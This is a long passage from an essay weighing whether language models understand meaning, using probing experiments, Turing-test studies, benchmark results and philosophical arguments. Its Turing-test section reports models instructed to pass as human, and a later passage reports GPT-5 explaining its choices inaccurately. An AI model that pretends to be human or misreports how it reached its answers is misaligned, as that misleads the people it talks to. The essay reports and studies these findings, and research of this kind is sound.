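Vafa and colleagues then gave each network two different routes that led to the same intersection, with the same final destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should treat the two alike. The networks scored between 0.05 and 0.50 on this test, where 1 is perfect. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the routes from the random-wandering network. It included streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers.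 When the researchers forced deliberately unhelpful detours at 10 percent of turns, the shortest-route network completed only 6 percent of its journeys. The researchers concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the networks and reached a different conclusion about one of them.

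| Training routes | Score on the two-route test | Intersections that researchers could read with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99.6% |

The random-wandering network had an accurate map, and Beckmann and colleagues showed that it used the map. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern of activity for its actual intersection with the pattern for another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the network's next move was the right one from the substituted intersection. When they used the pattern for a random intersection instead, the figure was 8 percent. They also found a kind of compass that tracked the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant places.

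The network went wrong because the patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of its activity. On long rides that were still far from their destination, the pattern for the taxi's true position weakened, and the pattern for some other intersection could become stronger. The network then chose a turn that was legal at that other intersection but illegal where the taxi was. In effect, its map was good, but it had lost track of the taxi's position. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues checked, including the 94 that failed the two-route test, the network had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection. The errors came later in the ride. When they strengthened the pattern for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. The score on the two-route test rose to 0.69, still well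 short of 1, so this correction alone doesn't remove all of the problem.

In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. This grouping coexists with an accurate map and even protects it, because confusing two intersections does no immediate harm if the same turns are legal at both. In 2025 Vafa and other researchers had also found that networks group situations by which moves are possible next, but they saw this as a sign that the networks miss the deeper structure. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, retrained the taxi networks and found that adding layers helped a great deal, while widening them made almost no difference.

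Behaviour was therefore misleading in both directions. The network that nearly always found the shortest route had little of the map, and the one whose routes implied an absurd map had nearly all of it. GPT-4 solved all of Vafa and colleagues' seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 when they checked whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. For the same reason, this low score shows that GPT-4's answers were inconsistent, but not whether it lacked an internal model of the seats or had one and used it unreliably.

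### When does a state count as a representation?

Almost everything carries information about something else, so philosophers look for stricter conditions. *Representation in large language models* proposes that a state inside a system represents a thing if four conditions hold:

- The state carries information about the thing, so that learning the state reduces uncertainty about the thing.
- The system can use that information.
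- Using it enables behaviour related to the thing that doesn't break down when circumstances change a little.
- The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

A paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but also about the ink at the factory that printed it. If you use the map to find your way, it represents the streets and not the ink, because nothing you do depends on its information about ink. If you only use it to mop up spilled milk, you aren't using it as a map. Unlike Williams's account, this one doesn't require success. The map still represents Toronto even if its user always holds it upside down and so reliably gets lost.

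The position states in the random-wandering taxi network and the board states in the Othello network seem to meet all four conditions. But the conditions don't fully settle what these states represent, and *Representation in large language models* deliberately leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks whether the current list is one of those that produce that board, and no intervention can separate the two. You could say that the network represents only a useful summary of its input. The same doubt arises about people, since what goes on in someone's head when they see a horse could represent the horse or only the light it reflects.

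Most philosophers also think that a representation must be capable of being wrong, as when you mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night. The taxi network is an unusually clear example. When the pattern for the wrong intersection takes over, the network makes an illegal turn. That turn makes sense if the network has misrepresented where the taxi is, and is hard to explain as simply any other way. Li and colleagues deliberately produced similar errors by making the Othello network's internal board differ from the real game.

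A sceptic can ask by whose standards these are errors, since the drinks machine made mistakes only by the standards of its owners. Beckmann and Queloz mention two possible answers. The better one is Coelho Mollo and Millière's, that training gives a state its function. Training strengthened the taxi network's position states because they led to turns that real streets allowed. A state that puts the taxi at the wrong intersection is therefore failing to do what training selected it for, whatever anyone now wants from the network. The other answer, which some philosophers accept, is that it is enough for other people to be able to judge a use correct or incorrect, but the drinks machine meets that standard too.

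### Three grades of understanding

A system can represent something without understanding it. A climate model represents jet streams in its numbers, and changing those numbers would change the weather it predicts, but nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz think that understanding consists in grasping connections and comes in three grades.

In conceptual understanding, a model connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects things with facts about them, as when it links the bridge to San Francisco, or keeps track of a changing situation, as the Othello network does. In principled understanding, it replaces separate facts with a rule that produces them.

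Their main example of the highest grade is a small network that learned to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 55 + 71 makes 13 because 126 is 13 more than 113. It first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it rapidly became almost perfect on new sums too. Researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle, so that adding numbers meant adding rotations. In simplified form, it scored each possible answer c to the sum a + b by

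Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

with five different values of k. Every term is at its highest when c is the right answer. Any single term also gives high scores to some wrong answers, but these differ from one k to another and largely cancel out.

This improves on asking whether AI understands, yes or no, because it specifies what to look for in each case. Still, by this standard a pocket calculator would seem to understand arithmetic too, since it uses a general method that works for every sum. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that engineers built the method into the calculator, while the network learned its method by compressing many examples. If that difference matters, understanding depends partly on a system's history, as meaning does for Coelho Mollo and Millière, and inspecting the finished mechanism isn't enough to tell whether a system understands.

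Large models rarely rely on one neat mechanism. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digits. Models can also contain a mechanism for valid logical argument that other mechanisms outweigh. For example, models were less likely to accept a valid argument with the premise "All apples are vegetations" than one of the same form with sensible premises. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. You therefore can't tell from a correct answer whether the model used a principle or a shortcut. Even if you find the principle inside the model, the model may not have used it for that answer.

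### Is structure inside a system still only structure?

Searle could accept all of these results. The people outside his room could send in Othello moves instead of questions. The rulebook would tell him to draw a grid of 64 boxes, change the squiggles in it after each move, and use it to choose his reply. If someone secretly altered one box, his next reply would be legal only on the altered board. He would pass the same test as the network and the crow without knowing that he was playing a game. So a working internal model isn't enough to make the man understand. Defenders of the systems reply will again say that we should look for understanding in the whole system, not in the man.

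The problem of what structure refers to also arises here. If you rotate an Othello board 180 degrees, C5 becomes F4 and D6 becomes E3, and every legal game is still legal. The rules therefore don't determine which of two opposite squares on a real board the network's state for C5 represents. The researchers make that connection when they label the squares for the probe. Rhee regards findings such as the bridge feature as indirect but important evidence for the derivative reference he attributes to language models, but not as evidence for anything stronger.

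The experiments do count against the claim that networks trained to predict sequences can learn only surface statistics. Many sceptics about meaning have relied on that claim, and it is false for the Othello network and for the taxi network trained on random routes. A sceptic can give up the claim and still hold that meaning needs more than structure, but then has to explain what else it needs.

The answer also has to work for animals. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. We explain its success by saying that its brain represents the feeder and the space around it, and the evidence is again a structure that the animal uses. If the squirrel's states are about the feeder and the taxi network's states aren't about Manhattan, the squirrel must have something that the network lacks. The squirrel has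 seen and climbed the feeder, and it may have conscious experience. A probe can't show whether meaning requires either of these, however accurate the map it finds.

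## Can a behavioural test tell understanding from symbol manipulation?

People have long judged whether others understand them by talking to them. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter particular words when prodded in particular ways, but denied that it could ever arrange words sensibly in the endless variety of situations people handle. He took that ability to be the only reliable outward sign of thought, as Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. Language models now have a great deal of this ability, so either they think or the sign is less reliable than Descartes supposed.

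### Turing's game

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to identify the woman, while the man pretends to be her. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the standard for passing. In what became the usual version, the machine competes with a person and both claim to be human.

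Jones and Bergen (2026) ran that version with 126 students and 158 online workers. They first reported results in 2025 and published the final ones in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system in two windows at once for up to five minutes, then had to pick the person. If interrogators couldn't tell the two apart, the machine would win half the games. The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and also gave some the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

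| AI system | Judged human after 5 minutes | Judged human after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

GPT-4.5 thus seemed human more often than the actual humans did. The models still passed in longer games with 205 other people, where interrogators had nearly three times as many messages to go on.

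It is less clear what passing the test shows. The persona gave GPT-4.5 no new knowledge about the world, yet it doubled the model's score, which is hard to explain if the interrogators were measuring understanding. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. One of the better reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Some people chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would never be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Humanlikeness may also vary from place to place. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finland and raises the question of whether the same model would pass in other social worlds.

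A machine can pass a behavioural test without writing as people do. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. A simple statistical classifier that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation distinguished people's answers from GPT-4's with 98 percent accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 92.5 percent. Human judges did better than chance but found GPT-5 harder to spot than GPT-4. GPT-5, acting as a judge, did better than the human judges. So a machine can pass because the judge misses differences between its writing and a person's. But these differences have little to do with understanding. Someone who writes English as a second language may understand a story as well as a native speaker does, even if their writing is easy to tell apart.

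People also tend to attribute understanding to a program that merely responds fluently, which is called the ELIZA effect. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but lasts with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better conversation might only strengthen the illusion.

### Every conversation in one table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse well without understanding anything, as long as the conversation was of limited length. Its programmers write out in advance every conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are all sensible. When you type "Hello", the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with "Hello" and prints the next line. When you reply, it finds one that starts with those three lines, and it repeats this until the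 conversation ends. It never works anything out, and Block concluded that whatever intelligence its answers display belongs to the people who wrote them. He used the machine to defend psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

The table would be very large. Suppose that a conversation has 1,000 positions and that each can hold any of 50,000 tokens, roughly the vocabulary of GPT-2. The number of possible conversations is

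50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ (10⁴·⁶⁹⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

Block's machine could work with fewer entries, since it needs only one reply to each thing you might type. If your messages fill half the positions, it needs 50,000⁵⁰⁰ entries, or about 10²³⁴⁹. Even if only ten tokens ever make sense at each of your positions, it needs 10⁵⁰⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

So no system that has passed a Turing test was a table of this kind. This doesn't refute Block, who needed the machine to be possible only in principle. His example shows that conversing well is not the same as being intelligent, but not that it is poor evidence of intelligence in any machine that someone could build. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (Ben-Yami, 2005) disputes the point of principle too, and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This argument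 has some merit, since a table that programmers filled in last year could respond sensibly to questions about this morning's news only by luck.

A table is even easier to rule out for arithmetic, since no finite table can hold the product of every two numbers. Even with a limit of 20 digits, the table would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, while the school method needs only the 100 products of single digits and a few rules. On this basis, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes that a system knows a domain if the system's description stays the same size while the number of independent outputs it can produce grows without limit. An electronic circuit that adds 32-bit numbers doesn't know addition by this definition, even if it never makes a mistake, because longer numbers would need more circuitry. Nobody could tell the circuit from a general program by its answers within the 32-bit range,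 but one question beyond that range would be enough to distinguish them.

The paper also concludes that, wherever we can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, meaning is choosing the right operations and putting them in the right order. Searle's axiom that syntax is not enough for semantics would then be false for arithmetic. But the paper defines correctness relative to a domain that someone has specified, and says that meaning consists of the arrangement of operations and the domain together. This brings back the difficulty about "x + x", because if people decide what "+" stands for, the program's meaning still looks derived. The argument does establish that a system that multiplies numbers of any length has a general method, but Searle's man could follow such a method too.

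### The same problem in different words

A model might recognise a familiar question without understanding it. One way to check is to change the question's details but keep the method needed to answer it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school maths problems from a popular test into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. A model that had grasped the method should do equally well on every version, but scores varied between versions and fell when the numbers changed.

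Adding an irrelevant remark to the problems lowered accuracy more, by as much as 65 percent across the set. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis, even though size doesn't affect the count.

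The models' mistake on the kiwi problem doesn't necessarily mean that they didn't know what the words meant, because children make a very similar one. In a French study from 1980, researchers told primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils combined the numbers and gave an age, but nobody would infer from this that they didn't know what a goat was. They had learned to expect every number in a maths problem to be needed for the answer, and a model trained on thousands of school problems could have picked up the same habit. The kiwi problem would be better evidence if we knew how many people of various ages also subtract the five.

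The scores also come from 2024 models, and AI has since contributed to the breakthroughs in mathematics that Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) discusses. A model can't recall a proof that nobody had written, so the claim that models solve only problems resembling those they have seen is out of date. How well current models ignore distractions, and so how often the kiwi problem would mislead them, is a separate question.

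### Defining a haiku and recognising one

If you can explain that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, people will assume you can recognise one. Exams depend on assumptions like this, since they cover only a few of the questions an examiner could ask. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that the assumption is reasonable for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short test will reveal the mistake.

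"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents a way of understanding a concept as a function f that classifies possible examples and definitions as valid or invalid. The correct function is f*. A set of questions is a keystone if any *human* f that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it on all others. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, if its f agrees with f* on the keystone but differs elsewhere. An exam that reliably tests people's understanding can therefore be unreliable for models, if they misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

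Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as a keystone in their experiment. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it had to write in one, it produced lines that didn't rhyme. When asked about those lines, it recognised that they didn't rhyme.

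Across the concepts the models had defined correctly, they failed on 40 percent of requests to produce an example and 40 percent of requests to edit one. When asked to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The published failure rate for this task is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 equals random guessing.

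In another test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to judge in a fresh conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, while o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did so about 1.5 percent of the time. So language models don't inevitably contradict themselves as often as GPT-4o did. But training for reasoning didn't help with everything. DeepSeek-R1, which has that training, failed on 52 percent of the editing tasks, compared with 36 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks it.

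No people took these tests. Mancoridis and colleagues say that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, which seems right for rhyme but is much less obvious for the other concepts. Plenty of students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one. The psychology items included online forum posts that experts had labelled for biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, and an ordinary reader who could define that fallacy might well disagree with the experts about a post. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one definition may be too weak a keystone, since we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula before crediting them with understanding it. They therefore counted only models that had also classified several examples correctly, and found that these did only modestly better on further examples. That strengthens their case against the models, but we won't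 know how unusual the models are until somebody measures how often people who pass the same keystone fail afterwards.

### When "France" means "plus"

De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) designed a test that seems to ask for pure symbol manipulation. In *Semantic Deception*, they gave models a list of new symbols for the digits and for "+" and "=", followed by a sum written in those symbols. In one item, "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign. A comma stands for 6, "answer" for 0, "in" for 7, "one" for 1 and "word" for the equals sign. The sum then reads

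what is the capital of France , answer in one word

which means 34825 + 6071 =. The right answer is 40896, and "Paris" is wrong.

Other versions of the same sums used meaningless letters, random words, or words that formed a statement. Each model attempted five sums ten times in each version. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| What the symbols look like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
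|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are identical in four of the five rows. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so it is safer not to rely much on either column. Answers like "Paris" were rare, at 6 percent for o1 and 10 percent for DeepSeek-R1 in the hardest condition. Far more often, a model treated the item as addition but got the sum wrong. De Leeuw and colleagues tried the Paris item on one later model, o3, which answered 9496, but a single answer is weak evidence about newer models. They reported no scores for people.

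They conclude that language models have no genuine capacity to reason and rely on associations from their training. But a model that adds worse when the symbols form a question is not treating them as empty shapes. A device that responded only to the shapes of symbols and the rules it had been given would add just as well with "France" as with "x₁₀". If someone relabelled a pocket calculator's keys with the words of the question, it would still get every sum right, because the labels mean nothing to it.

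If Searle had to do these sums in his room and the symbols were Chinese characters that formed a question about France, he wouldn't notice the question. If they were English words, he might find himself thinking of Paris, and he would be distracted because he understood them. The Stroop effect, known since the 1930s, is a simple case of this. People are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue, but someone who can't read English doesn't have this trouble with English words. So in people, this kind of interference is a sign that they can read.

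A sceptic could reasonably reply that a model may have learned that "Paris" tends to follow "the capital of France" without knowing what either expression refers to, and that this association could also interfere with addition. The experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations. However, requests and questions impaired o1 and DeepSeek-V3 while meaningful statements did not, which hints that meaning alone doesn't cause the interference. A better test would use questions that nobody has asked before but that anyone who understood them could answer, such as whether a grand piano would fit in a kettle. If those interfered with the sum as much as famous questions do, the frequency of the exact words couldn't be the reason.

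### Would a person do better?

People's reasoning also depends on what the symbols are about. In the Wason selection task, you see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. You need the E and the 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people leave out the 7. They do much better on a problem with the same logical form in which the cards describe drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. It is then obvious that you need to check what a 16-year-old is drinking.

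*Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) mentions such results as a sign that people's symbols are part of a wider body of knowledge, which normally helps them to reason. So a test on which the ideal performer ignores content is a test of formal reasoning, and people wouldn't get full marks on it. This doesn't excuse a model that gets most of its sums wrong, because an adult with a pencil would presumably translate the words into digits and then work only with the digits. But most of this evidence relies on assumptions about how people would perform. In the Turing test, each machine competes directly with a person, while researchers who use the other tests often compare models with an imaginary human who understands everything and is never careless.

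### Lessons from a horse

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Hans had been reacting to tiny movements that people made without realising it when he reached the right number. More sums of the usual kind would never have shown this, however many he got right.

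In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites the horse as a warning. She regards AI as an "alien intelligence" that may reach its answers by non-human means, and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, who can't explain themselves. Language models can produce explanations, but these aren't a reliable guide to how they reach their answers. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5 how it had told human answers from AI ones, its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices.

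Pfungst thought of another way Hans could be getting the answers, then arranged a case in which that way would fail. Changing the numbers in a maths problem similarly tests whether a model has memorised the solution. Failures can also have more than one explanation. A baby who doesn't reach for a hidden toy may know where it is but be unable to coordinate the reach. A model that writes a bad rhyme may have the concept of rhyme but lack good information about how words sound, because it receives them as numbered tokens. Asking it to judge rhymes in a phonetic spelling would help show whether it lacks the concept or only the information about sound.

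### Symbol use by degrees

Santoro and colleagues would drop the question of whether a system understands symbols, yes or no, and describe how well it uses them. They start from the idea of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce that a symbol means something only *to* someone, by a convention that could have been different. A fluent user of symbols should therefore behave like someone who knows this. They look for several abilities, each of which comes in degrees:

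- accepting a convention, such as learning a new word from its definition
- creating one, for example by inventing a term to make an explanation clearer
- seeing how a symbol bears on the rest of the system it belongs to
- changing a meaning on purpose, as mathematicians did when they extended "number" to complex numbers
- using the meaning to guide reasoning, and explaining why a step is justified

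In 2021 they found that language models were good at accepting conventions and could sometimes create a concept when prompted. They found little evidence that models created or changed conventions to pursue a goal of their own, or that models understood their own reasoning. These findings concern models that are now several generations old. They said stronger evidence would include a model constructing a new mathematical concept in order to prove something new, and it is now practical to check for this.

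The list also gives a better description of what *Semantic Deception* measured, which is flexibility. To add correctly when "France" means "plus", a model has to set aside an old convention for a new one. If its answer drifts towards Paris, it has learned the old convention too well to do that. Small children can be inflexible about words too, and we don't conclude that the words mean nothing to them.

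Scoring by degrees makes disagreements easier to settle, because two people can agree that a model accepts definitions well but revises them badly, even if they disagree about whether it understands them. But the criteria concern only behaviour, so Searle's room could meet them by inventing terms and defending them in Chinese, without, in his view, understanding any of it.

### What a believer and a sceptic should bet on

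A sceptic who holds what Haugeland called the poor substitute claim thinks that current models match familiar text and will therefore perform worse than something that understands. This sceptic should expect different results from careful versions of these tests than a believer who thinks that the models understand much of what they process.

| Test | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded problems | Scores fall about as much as people's do | Scores fall further the less the wording resembles the training text, even if people find it no harder |
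| Defining and applying | Mistakes fit together, like those of someone who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables | Mistakes contradict one another |
| Misleading symbols | A new question distracts a model as much as a famous one | Only familiar sequences of words distract it |

In the middle row, GPT-4o often contradicts itself, which fits the sceptic's view, while o3-mini rarely does, which fits the believer's. Judging the other two rows requires data from people or new kinds of question.

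The believer and the sceptic should both expect scores to rise on any test once it is public, because developers can train on similar items, so a high score on an old test favours neither view. Both should also expect some drop when a problem is made unfamiliar, since that happens to people who understand it. A sceptic who makes only the hollow shell claim has no reason to predict a different result from the believer on any row. Searle stipulated that the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker, which includes answering reworded questions, applying definitions and, if a native speaker would, getting distracted by Paris.

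## Must a general intelligence operate with meaning?

The claim that AGI must operate with meaning can be a prediction or a definition, and proposals that tie AGI to meaning often mix the two. The prediction is that systems without meaning will fail at some tasks. This is a version of Haugeland's poor substitute claim, and experiments can count against it. The definition excludes such systems from general intelligence however well they perform, so no experiment can refute it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* makes a similar distinction between the "easy problem" of explaining and reproducing what meaning enables people to do and the "hard problem" of how physics gives rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding.

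### Definitions that a programmer could use

Victor Senkevich states the requirement most directly. In *Existence and perception as the basis of AGI*, Senkevich (2022) wrote that AGI, "as is known", should operate with meanings, and that this distinguishes it from AI. A revised version (Senkevich, 2024) changed "as is known" to "I believe". He thinks that programs can play chess, drive cars and recognise faces without meanings, but that a machine that imitates human thinking needs them. He says existing definitions of meaning are too loose to program, and offers "ready-to-code" definitions instead. Both versions are preprints by an independent researcher, and neither reports a working program.

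Senkevich starts with existence. For him, to exist is to belong to a set:

E(e, S) ≡ e ∈ S

Here e is the thing in question and S is the set. The square root of −1, for example, doesn't exist among the real numbers but does exist among the complex numbers. If nobody has specified a set, the thing's existence is undefined. The other definitions build on this one:

- A relation is any interaction or connection between elements of a set.
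- A datum is a representation of a single element of perception, such as one result of an interaction.
- A meaning is a representation of a single act of relation, so it captures how the interaction works as well as its result.
- Knowledge is a collection of meanings.
- Intelligence is "an operator of meanings", a subject that works out for itself which relations exist.

Senkevich illustrates the definitions with the number π. Each decimal digit is a datum, and any selection of digits is data. A formula for π is knowledge, and a formula for calculating any digit is a meaning. Someone who memorised a million digits would then have only data, while a short program that could calculate them would contain a meaning. This is close to the contrast between Block's table of conversations and a general method. The distinction is useful, but it is between two kinds of representation, neither of which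 has to be about anything outside mathematics.

### Have people been to the Moon?

Senkevich wants an AGI to answer questions with the help of simple sentence structures, which he calls patterns of meaning. In his example, someone asks "Have people been to the Moon?" and the machine's knowledge base contains the sentence "American astronauts flew to the Moon". Both fit the same pattern:

| | Subject | Predicate | Object |
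|---|---|---|---|
| Question | people | have been to | the Moon |
| Stored sentence | American astronauts | flew to | the Moon |

The objects match, but to connect the rest, the machine has to infer that astronauts are people and that anyone who flew to the Moon has been there. Senkevich classifies these steps as abduction, Peirce's name for forming a hypothesis that would explain the facts. He points out that the second step is unreliable, because astronauts might set off for the Moon and not reach it. In 1970, the crew of Apollo 13 flew around the Moon but couldn't land.

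To handle such doubts, Senkevich proposes a logic with three values: yes, no and unknown. A "yes" or "no" ends the inquiry, while "unknown" starts another round. He doesn't work out the values for the Moon question, but they follow from the usual rules for such a logic. A statement with several parts joined by "and" is true if every part is true, false if any part is false, and otherwise unknown. It is true that astronauts are people and that they flew to the Moon, but unknown whether they arrived. So the answer is unknown, and the machine has to look for more data, such as a record that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon.

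This is a sensible way to deal with missing information, but it works less well for Senkevich's other example, "Have you stopped drinking cognac in the morning?" A woman who has never drunk cognac can't give a straight yes or no because the question wrongly assumes she used to, not because she lacks information. A machine that recorded her answer as "unknown" would keep collecting facts about her without ever settling the question.

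The difficult step in the Moon example is inferring that someone who flew somewhere has been there. Senkevich says abduction can use semantics or an ontology (a stored classification of things and their relations) for this step. So the machine needs prior knowledge that people who fly somewhere usually arrive, much as Schank's program needed its script. Senkevich argues that an AGI could grow from a very simple model because there are only a few patterns of inference. But a few patterns can still require a huge number of facts, and he doesn't explain how the machine would learn them.

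### Which programs would qualify?

Senkevich allows a meaning to be a representation of any kind, including a formula, an algorithm or program code. The program that prints digits of π therefore contains a meaning, and a computer that runs it seems to operate with that meaning. Searle could run the Moon program in his room and hand back the character for "yes" without knowing that anyone had asked about the Moon. If meanings can be lines in his rulebook, a program can operate with them and still lack the understanding that Searle said programs lack. He could therefore repeat his argument about any AGI that met Senkevich's definition.

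Senkevich also requires an intelligence to create its own ontology by interacting with its surroundings, which would exclude the π program. He calls a machine whose ontology comes from outside just a "software robot". This criterion is more promising, but it seems to favour the Othello network over his own AGI. The basic version of his AGI starts with patterns that someone has given it and only checks people's questions against stored sentences, which makes it sound like a software robot. The Othello network developed states for the squares of a board that nobody had described to it. Senkevich denies that neural networks operate with knowledge and says that they rely on pre-training, but he doesn't explain why an ontology that a network forms during training can't be its own.

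He also describes no test for whether a system operates with meanings, so two people who accepted all of his definitions could still disagree about whether a given system was an AGI.

### What Senkevich expected language models to fail at

Senkevich's later, undated paper, *Reasoning AI (RAI), Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cognition*, makes the theory easier to test. He accepts that language models may have a partial, "Bayesian" understanding. Statistics about words give them something like common sense or intuition, which he compares to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking. He says they lack "Boolean" understanding, the ability to reason logically step by step, which he compares to Kahneman's slow thinking. An AGI would need both kinds of understanding.

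Senkevich predicts that systems that use statistics instead of logic will give averaged answers, which will be correct nearly always in simple cases and "almost never" in complex ones. He also predicts that language models won't be able to solve problems that require redefining the space of alternatives, and that making the models larger won't help.

Senkevich doesn't think that finding the best chess move is an act of cognition, because the rules fix the player's alternatives. He seems to think cognition involves going beyond the given alternatives, as in his example of √−1. No real number has a square of −1, so you have to extend the numbers to find one that does. He says that discovering a new mathematical formula is "apparently" an act of cognition. Searching a knowledge base apparently isn't, which is awkward for his basic AGI, since answering the Moon question is largely such a search.

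Two of his arguments for these predictions are weak. The first is that prediction can't replace understanding, because predicting the digits of π is useless when you need the formula. But training a network to predict can lead it to a formula. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 found a general method, although its training only rewarded correct answers.

Senkevich's second argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. No program can compute this length for every string. Senkevich concludes that reasoning is generally not computation, though he thinks software could still carry it out. But anything software does is computation. And no one has shown that people can always find the shortest program, so the theorem doesn't show that people have an ability machines lack.

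### Two proofs from November 2026

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, long an open problem about quantum computers, implies that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, writes that the proof has a certificate from the proof checker Lean and that human experts have read and understood it.

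A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also found with AI that same month. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859 and was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

These results contradict the prediction that language models will almost never be right in complex cases. Nobody had written either proof before, so a model couldn't produce one by averaging existing proofs of the same theorem. A long proof is also unlikely to be correct by luck, because a single invalid step can ruin it.

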